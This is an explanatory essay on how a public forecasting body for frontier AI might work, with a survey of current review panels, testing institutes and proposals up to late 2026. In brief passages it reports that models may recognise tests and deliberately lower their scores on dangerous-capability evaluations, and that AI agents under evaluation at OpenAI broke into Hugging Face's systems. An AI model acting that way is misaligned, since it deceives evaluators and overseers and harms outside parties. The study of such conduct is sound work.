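# Public forecasting bodies for frontier AI: how they could be designed and whether they would help

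## What a public forecasting body is and why one is proposed for AI

A public forecasting body is an institution whose ongoing job is to publish forecasts and briefings for governments and the public. National weather services forecast storms, and fiscal offices such as the US Congressional Budget Office forecast deficits and public debt. A forecast gives a probability or range for a future event or quantity, and is precise enough to check later. For some years researchers have proposed public bodies to monitor frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to measure the capabilities and impacts of AI systematically. In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an international observatory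 that would also publish predictions, mainly about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

The case for such a body starts with the gap between how fast AI advances and how fast governments make rules. A government may need a year to draft a rule and another to bring it into force. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend continued, a legislature that started work when AI agents could finish one-hour programming jobs would see its law take effect two years later, when they could finish jobs of about 11 hours at the slower rate or 64 at the faster. The trend could break, and it covers only software tasks, but even the slower rate would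 leave the drafters with a rather different technology from the one they studied.

A few companies hold the best evidence about frontier AI systems. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the UN panel's count, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes briefings to American policymakers as infrequent, general and sanitised. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what current systems can do. OpenAI, itself a developer, also wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that effective governance requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving.

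An episode from 2026 shows both problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were markedly better than earlier AI models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the White House then hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The agency that defends American critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP adds that all this followed more than a year of warnings. This weakens the case for a forecasting body, because if officials were still unprepared after a year's notice, another forecast might have changed nothing. A supporter of such a body could reply that scattered warnings are easy to ignore when nobody in government has a duty to answer them. IFP itself recommends more money and staff for the government's AI testing centre,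 and its account does not show whether an official forecast would have led officials to act.

### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, uses the same term and describes the risk of acting too early, which may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, as well as the risk of waiting for conclusive data, which may leave people exposed.

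Suppose criminals will take up a dangerous capability *d* months after clear evidence of it appears, and a countermeasure takes *L* months to build. If *L* is smaller than *d*, defenders can wait for the evidence and still finish in time. If *L* is larger, they have to start *L* − *d* months before the evidence exists. For example, if hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software and attackers need six months to adopt a new model, the hospitals must start a year before the evidence appears, so they have to rely on a forecast. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) bases its proposal for an early warning system on this problem of lead time. It argues that without changes in government, AI-powered threats are likely to arise before defenders can prepare.

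A forecast can estimate the probability of a harm, but someone must still choose between acting and waiting. The probability needed to justify acting depends on what the action costs. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million and would avert a $20 million loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 5%. If the precaution costs $10 million, the probability must be above 50%. A modest probability can therefore justify inexpensive preparations without justifying a ban.

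Governments can hardly avoid making predictions about AI. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, expect most early AI regulation to rest on projections rather than robust evidence. Projections in bills and ministerial speeches usually carry no probability, and nobody goes back to score them. Giving officials earlier access to new models would only partly help. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* warns that such access may not by itself provide thorough, long-run foresight. Tests of this year's models do not measure what later models will be able to do.

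### Evaluating, assessing, forecasting and advising

People who call for "better information about AI" may have any of four jobs in mind. The use of AI in cyberattacks illustrates how they differ.

*Evaluating* a model means testing what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gives models hacking tasks of graded difficulty. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* reports that models succeeded at under 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), such results are published to show what frontier systems can and cannot currently do.

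*Assessing* means reviewing what all the existing evidence shows, including test results. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues considered both a competition in which one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. They concluded that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

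*Forecasting* means putting a number on something that has not happened yet. For example, a forecaster might be asked how likely it is that, by 31 December 2027, a national cyber agency will publicly state that an AI agent acting without human direction carried out an intrusion that stopped a hospital, water or power service for more than 24 hours. A forecaster who answers 8% gives an estimate that the assessment does not contain, and anyone can check the outcome in January 2028.

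*Advising* on policy means saying what to do about the 8%. For example, an adviser might say whether the law should require developers to give hospitals and grid operators a new model some months before its public release, so that they can find their own weaknesses first. Two people who agree on the 8% can still disagree about such a law, because the answer also depends on what would be lost through the delay, who would lose it, and how much risk a society will accept.

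Confusing these jobs leads to mistakes. A model's 50% success rate on apprentice tasks measures its performance on that test, not the probability of any event outside it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. An assessment also gives less guidance about the future than readers may expect. The same reviewers call it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. That is a fair account of the evidence, but almost no outcome could contradict it. The reviewers turned to an outside group, the Forecasting Research Institute, for more specific expectations, and made no specific policy recommendations.

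The UN panel separated assessment from forecasting even more sharply. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief on the incident that separates what the breach showed from where the same mechanisms might lead. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. An official setting next year's cyber defence budget can learn a good deal from such a brief, but it does not provide a probability to work with.

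Some proposals deliberately combine forecasting with regulation. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI-based forecasting systems read-only access to every frontier laboratory and using their probabilities of disaster to trigger regulation. This would save time in an emergency, but it would also give every company subject to the rule a reason to fight over the forecast. A body that only publishes its forecasts faces less of that pressure.

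### Shared situational awareness

Egan and colleagues use "situational awareness" to mean a government's ability to monitor emerging AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they imply for security and society. One government can have it alone and in secret. Situational awareness is shared when people have the same picture of what is happening and what is likely to happen, and know that others have it too.

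The last clause can determine what governments do. Suppose two governments, A and B, have each privately learned that the next generation of models will be dangerous to deploy without new safeguards. Each can hold its companies back or let them press on. The result is worth 4 points to each government if both hold back and 2 to each if both press on. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If A puts probability *q* on B holding back, then holding back is worth 4*q* to A, and pressing on is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is the better choice for A only when *q* exceeds two thirds.

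Now suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has discovered the danger. A government that hasn't discovered it will press on, so *q* can be at most one half for A, and A presses on. B reasons the same way, so neither government restrains itself, even though both know the facts and would prefer mutual restraint.

Even a report from A's spies that B knows does not help much, because B is still unsure about A and so presses on. A can follow B's reasoning, so A presses on too. A forecast that both governments trust, and that each sees the other receive, removes the doubt at every level. A confidential exchange between the two could in principle do the same, but it would leave out the companies, the legislatures and every other state.

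The example also shows that information alone may not lead both governments to stop. Even if both know everything, pressing on together remains a stable outcome, because neither gains by stopping alone. If pressing on alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, pressing on would be the better choice whatever the other government did. The governments would then need an enforceable agreement, and a forecast could not replace it. People disagree about how closely the real contest over AI resembles each case.

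### The weather service as a model

Mulgan and colleagues took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. The IPCC mainly reviews published research and reports what it shows. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report. A national weather service is a closer model for a forecasting body, because it takes measurements, makes predictions from them and scores those predictions.

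A weather service starts by observing the present state of the atmosphere with ground stations, balloons, radar and satellites. Computers then use the equations of physics to model how that state will change. They run the model many times from slightly different starting points, because the measurements are never exact. Forecasters turn the spread of results into a forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. When the danger passes a threshold fixed in advance, the service issues a warning that tells users such as a harbour master or a school what to expect. Finally, the service verifies its forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Over many days on which it forecast a 70% chance of rain, it should have rained on about 70% of them. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

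An AI body would need its own version of each part. It would observe test results, computing power, incidents and how developers use models internally. Modelling is the weakest part at present. The OECD essay notes that climate science has large datasets and complex models, while AI research lacks widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting, and that expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries. Warnings and verification look easier to copy, at least in principle.

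But AI differs from the weather in ways that more funding can't change. One is that the events that matter most seldom repeat. If a forecaster gives events a 10% chance, it takes roughly 36 independent cases to tell whether they happen 10% or 20% of the time, using a gap of two standard errors. Separating 1% from 2% takes about 400. A single weather station supplies 400 daily outcomes in 13 months. An AI body that asked 20 such questions a year would need 20 years, and by then the early answers would concern obsolete technology. It could instead ask many short-range questions about test scores, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting rare disasters.

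Unlike the weather, the subjects of an AI forecast can also conceal information from the forecaster. Developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and so do governments with military programmes. AI models pose a further problem that no other forecasting office faces. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models may recognise when they are being tested, and could then lower their scores on tests of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or on their own. A body that relied on these artificially low scores would underestimate the models' dangerous abilities.

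Finally, unlike a weather forecast, a published forecast about AI can help cause or prevent the event it describes, because people in AI companies and governments read forecasts and react to them.

Whether a public forecasting body for AI is worth building therefore depends first on whether it can be accurate, and trusted by people who distrust one another, when the events are rare and the evidence belongs to the companies it would report on. If so, it also depends on whether governments and companies would make better decisions with its forecasts than without them. An accurate body may not improve decisions, because officials can ignore it, as they seem to have ignored a year of warnings before Mythos. If a trusted body is wrong, it will mislead everyone who relies on it at the same time.

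## Who assesses and forecasts AI now, and what has been proposed

Several organisations already do part of what a public forecasting body for AI would do. Governments sponsor two international reviews of the evidence and fund institutes that test models, while private groups make most of the forecasts. The table compares these organisations as of December 2026. Its last column covers only probabilities that an organisation publishes as its own and that someone could later check against events.

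| Body | Main task | Access to unreleased models | What it publishes, and how often | Own checkable probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | None of its own | A main report about once a year | No, but it presents forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for all UN members | None announced | An annual report, with briefs in between | No |
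| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and studies safeguards | Yes, by agreement with developers | Test results and research through the year | Not as a regular product |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Tests models and writes guidance on testing | Yes, by agreement with developers | Guidance; its reports on models had stopped by August 2026 | No |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | Advises the EU's AI Office and alerts it to serious risks | Indirect, through the European Commission | Advice and alerts, as the need arises | No |
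| METR, a US non-profit | Measures what AI agents can do on their own | For some models, by agreement with developers | Evaluation reports as models appear | Occasionally |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | Tracks computing power, models and test scores | Usually none | Databases and frequent analyses | Occasionally |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys experts and skilled forecasters | None | Survey reports several times a year | Yes |
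| Metaculus | Runs an open forecasting website | None | Continuously updated forecasts | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, a US non-profit | Writes scenarios and models the timing of AI progress | None | Scenarios and revised timelines | Yes |

### The two international reviews

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began when governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a team of over 30 writers has full discretion over the text, while an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gives only technical feedback. The listed countries include China but not the United States, even though American companies build many of the leading models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that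 reviewed the 2026 edition. Developers could therefore point out errors about their own systems, but the writers decided what to change.

The writers work from existing research and do not test models themselves. For the 2026 edition, they also used scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. A scenario describes one way events could go. It can help a ministry plan, but it can't be scored against what later happens unless it comes with a probability. The institute's forecasts can be scored, which probably makes the 2026 edition the closest an official review of AI has come to publishing forecasts. However, the writers did not produce or score these forecasts themselves.

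A yearly review also goes out of date quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the February 2026 edition appeared, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An official still relying on the first edition by then would have had a figure too low by a factor of three or more.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel plans its next annual report for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, and promises shorter briefs on fast-moving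 issues. If the doubling trend that the panel cited continues, the software tasks that AI systems can complete will become 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in the ten months between the two reports. Officials may therefore get much of the panel's practical value from the briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face breach.

The panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Because the panel's members come from 37 countries, this rule makes its findings hard for any one government to dismiss, but it also makes forecasting difficult. Suppose 30 members put the chance of some disaster within two years at 2%, and the other ten at 30%. They would have no consensus to report, except perhaps that the chance is uncertain. A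 forecasting body could publish the average, 9%, along with the spread of opinion, which would show officials that a quarter of the experts were seriously worried.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and both reviews rely heavily on the same published research, so readers shouldn't count them as two independent opinions when they agree. Few governments can check either review. According to The Standard, the UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models.

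### The institutes that test models

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's science and technology department, sees more than the reviewers do because developers voluntarily let it test some of their models before release. It publishes many of its results, including those of its cyber tests, and anyone can extend the trend in those results into 2027. But the institute has no regular publication in which it gives probabilities for future events and later scores its forecasts.

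The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission may then use its legal powers to demand documents or test the model. An alert differs from a public forecast because it concerns a model that the experts already have reason to suspect, and it goes to a regulator first.

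The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to an Associated Press report, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

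The same report says that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, so it is less certain than the vacancy or the missing reports. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Its annual allocation is only $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

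The centre still does some public work. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated 24 November 2026, NIST asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. A month earlier, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had published a chemistry benchmark, or standard test, that it made with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right roughly 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having dangerous uses.

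Forecasters could use these results because a model that knows more chemistry and rarely refuses to share it is more useful to a poisoner. Repeated tests would show how fast this was changing. But the scores came from a company, and the government published no estimate of what they mean for the chance of an attack. Draft guidance on how to test models also doesn't replace regular public test results. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

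### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Trump told the Force to keep America the world leader in AI, protect Americans' interests, and deal with consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

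Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The review could help forecasters, who need a count of past incidents to estimate the rate of future ones.

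A public forecasting body would need more distance from policy than this. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that the risk of not being first is high, and the officials assessing the dangers of rapid progress are also responsible for keeping America ahead. They may still write a candid report, and an intelligence chief has access to evidence that an academic panel lacks. But the report will combine an assessment with policy advice, and readers who reject the advice will have a reason to doubt the assessment. ABC News reports that Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, but neither request creates a standing duty to publish forecasts.

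Members of the administration's AI task force met six technology companies on 3 December to discuss the voluntary safety accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance. Auditors could collect the kind of evidence a forecaster needs, but none of these milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

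The White House statement on the meeting also included a brief public risk assessment. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but it is almost impossible to check later, because people can disagree about what counts as immediate or widespread. A forecast would have given, say, the probability that within 12 months NIST will tell federal agencies to stop using an approved encryption method because of a weakness that an AI system helped to find. Because the companies that made the discoveries joined in the reassurance, an outsider would also want to know what evidence the government had examined itself.

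The Justice Department has set up its own task force to act as its point of contact with the Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation. None of these duties requires it to forecast AI capabilities.

### Private forecasts and the missing public job

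Most checkable forecasts about AI come from private groups. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus lets anyone with an account forecast and publishes the combined result. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues in 2025. METR and Epoch AI mainly take measurements and sometimes extrapolate from them. The accuracy of these groups' forecasts varies, and groups without access to unreleased models have to base their forecasts on what developers have chosen to reveal.

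In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said their employers were close to fully automating AI research. IFP examined the claim the following month. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated full automation by 2028, while METR, using a simple model, estimated that AI would be doing over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

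These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because the companies' leaders might call research "fully automated" while people still do a few tasks. But if the last 1% of tasks is the hardest, full automation could come years after 99% automation, and the gap between METR and the companies would be wider than four years. A legislator deciding whether to act before 2028 needs to know which reading is right, but no public office is responsible for asking everyone the same precisely worded question.

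Officials face a similar problem with evidence about the present. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anthropic also ran a project on an open problem in AI safety in which its models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, outsiders can't simply dismiss such results, because developers see their best systems before anyone else does. IFP concludes that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure, understand and forecast the pace of these changes, and that properly evaluating the employees' claims will take more than open letters and companies' private studies.

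No body with both regular access to unreleased models and a public mandate publishes probabilities on a fixed schedule and scores them afterwards. The British and American institutes can see some unreleased models, but they mainly produce tests and guidance. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus publish scorable numbers, but nobody in government has to read them, and no developer has to show either organization anything. Governments take notice of the international reviews, but these reviews have no access to unreleased models and don't publish scorable forecasts.

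For test results that are already safe to publish, the job might not need a new institution, because a government institute could pass them to private forecasters. But the most informative results often concern models that a company hasn't announced, or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and these shouldn't be posted on a public forecasting website.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

The early proposals were for international bodies. The Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have published predictions, a database of incidents, a register of important AI systems, figures on AI spending and use, and an annual report. It would also have helped governments to draft laws. An international organisation would have owned all this, much as the UN's climate panel belongs to its member governments. The observatory is the proposal closest to a weather service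 because it would have collected its own observations, which would have required the cooperation of every major AI country.

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also in 2023. Governments would own it, and experts would use it to agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Its main product would be a consensus account of the science. They assigned setting standards, spreading access to the technology and doing safety research to three other institutions, so the Commission would not have to enforce anything.

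In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, again modelled on the climate panel. It would have published regular, independent evaluations of the state of AI, its risks and its likely timelines, without recommending policies. Because it would have covered timelines, its work would have been closer to forecasting than a pure review of past research. Two of its sponsors ran AI companies at the time, Suleyman at Inflection AI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Their support suggested that some developers would cooperate, but it also meant that people the panel would report on had helped to design it.

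Days later, the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a report but put off creating a permanent institution. The British Crown holds the copyright to the report's second edition, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers control the text, but without a permanent institution, their work depends on a host government's continued support.

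By 2024 the UN was also considering a scientific panel. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues considered how the two efforts should fit together and proposed two tracks. The UN would produce broad periodic reports with deep involvement from member states. A separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, would report every year only on the risks of advanced AI. The UN reports would have more political legitimacy, and the scientists could work faster on a narrower subject.

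The 2026 arrangement looks much like this plan. The UN panel covers topics from farming to child safety, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, partly to complement it. One difference is that the UN panel's members are independent experts who do not speak for their governments. Both tracks review evidence, and the plan gave nobody a duty to forecast.

The UN created its panel in August 2025, and researchers at Oxford offered advice on how it should work. Also in 2025, Egan and colleagues treated situational awareness as a capacity that the US government should have. A government that produces its own forecasts can use classified intelligence and act without waiting for other countries. It can also keep the forecasts secret from Congress, the public and rival governments.

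In 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, took up horizon scanning, a routine search for early signs of new technologies and threats. A horizon scan usually produces a list of things to watch, which can stop an office from overlooking a danger. That is useful after the experience with Mythos, but a list without probabilities gives a budget official little help in choosing among the items.

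IFP's August 2026 plan is the most detailed proposal for the American centre. Congress would give the centre at least $84 million a year. Based on ABC News's figures, that is more than eight times its current allocation and about what Britain spends on its own institute. Congress would also empower the centre to advise senior officials and frontier AI companies directly. The centre would write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability gains and help lead work on technology to verify what AI developers are doing. Companies would publicly share information about trends in automated research, and Congress would legislate for more transparency.

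IFP also wants to set thresholds for automated research in advance. If one were crossed, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power away from the riskiest work and towards safety research or the wider use of existing AI. Such a rule needs forecasting, because people who notice a crossing only after it happens have no time to prepare. Yet none of IFP's 23 recommendations creates a regular public forecast. The centre would advise officials and companies directly, and the public would see mainly its guidelines. Abaluck's plan to put automated forecasters inside the laboratories would produce probabilities, which IFP's plan does not, but it ties them to regulation.

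With $84 million, the centre could hire more testers and perhaps a forecasting team. But the federal government would own the larger centre, and events since August have shown the problems that can cause. The money alone would not give the centre a permanent director or let it publish a finding that the White House disliked.

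## What the body would need to observe

A public forecasting body for AI would have to watch at least seven things. Outsiders can see some of them, such as new data centres, quite well and others hardly at all. The table gives a rough grade for how well outsiders can see each one as of December 2026. A quantity with a high grade may still be a poor guide to danger.

| Quantity | What a forecaster would want to know | What outsiders can see | Visibility |
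|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Number and type of chips, and who uses them | Company spending, power use, export licences | High for totals, lower for users |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on each model | Mostly estimates | Medium |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on the same tests over time | Scores for most released models | High, but easy to misread |
| Internal model capability | Test results for unreleased models | Developers' announcements and a few outside evaluations | Low |
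| AI's share of AI research | Which tasks AI agents do, and how often people step in | Some companies' own figures | Low |
| Incidents | Date, cause and severity, including events that did no harm | Cases that a developer or victim discloses | Low, and often late |
| Safeguards | How often protections work in practice | Written safety plans and some test results | Medium for plans, low for performance |

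The signals that are easiest to observe tend to be the furthest from any harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, grades six signals that people use to forecast artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It rates three as highly robust: trends in computing power, capital investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data behind it, get a medium rating. Specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact get low ratings.

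These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is. Sarma and colleagues warn that the ratings don't measure how well the signal predicts anything, and that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability. A forecaster could know the size of every data centre and still not know whether the next model can carry out a cyberattack on its own.

### From chips to internal models

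Large data centres are hard to hide, and most of them are in the United States. Egan and colleagues put the American share of the world's computing power at about 74% in 2025, with private owners holding almost 94% of that. It is harder to tell who is using the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped as of that month, so a forecaster who counted licences would have overestimated China's supply. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, which a count based on the chips' location would have missed. Commerce moved to limit this practice in November.

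Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders usually estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁶ operations. Someone who knows only the number and type of chips has to guess the other two figures, which leaves a much wider range of possible totals. At 20% of top speed for 30 days, the same chips would perform half as many operations. At 50% for 100 days, they would perform more than four times as many.

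Developers used to publish these details. GovAI notes that OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. GovAI proposed that companies voluntarily send the British government a "training run report" covering planned computing power and test results, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before release. The first report would be especially useful to a forecaster because it would describe a model that doesn't exist yet. But computing power alone is a weaker guide to capability than it once was. According to IFP, outsiders still don't understand well how progress depends on a newer kind of training, which uses problems whose answers a computer can check.

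IFP lists five categories of information that would help outsiders follow the automation of AI research:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, including how internally deployed models perform on long or messy tasks
- skills that AI research needs, such as debugging code and choosing experiments
- each company's own use of AI in research, including how often people review the work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones
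- risk management practices and incidents
- behaviour specifications, which set out the values and rules that a company trains its models to follow.

American law requires little public disclosure about capabilities, research skills or companies' use of AI in research. IFP would leave this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications. It argues that leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, so publishing them would reveal little. That is plausible for scaling laws but less so for the gap between a company's internal and public models, which rivals and investors would want to know. IFP accepts that such figures are sensitive but thinks the public interest outweighs this. Under its plan, a forecaster would still depend on the companies' goodwill for some of the best early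 signs of rapid progress.

The share of AI research done by AI is also difficult to define. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code, 10 choosing experiments and 10 interpreting results. If AI takes over all the coding, it has automated half of the researcher's hours, but the researcher still makes all the decisions. Even if the coding becomes instant, a project that used to take 40 hours still takes 20, so research at most doubles in speed. A forecaster would need to know which tasks AI had taken over, and company records of which code and experiments came from AI agents would help to show this.

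Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is not a good substitute for measuring it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to their effect in 2026. But the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about staff impressions, which IFP includes among the things companies should share.

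### When published scores mislead

Benchmark scores are public and easy to collect, but they can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. One reason is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. A forecaster looking only at MMLU would have seen progress almost stop while AI systems were learning to do much longer tasks.

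Harder tests have avoided saturation only briefly. Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as an example of a test designed to resist saturation. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, 14 months after launching it.

Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces a memorized answer instead of working it out. Sarma and colleagues cite a check in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. It did so correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that the test may have been in its training data. Sometimes the tested version of a model differs from the one people can use. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released.

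Sarma and colleagues favour benchmarks with fresh questions every month and private test sets under strict access controls. These make leaks less likely, but changing the questions makes trends harder to follow. If scores fall from 80% to 60% when the questions change, the new questions may be harder. A forecasting body would have to run some older models on each new version to make the scores comparable, so it would need continued access to those models.

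### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

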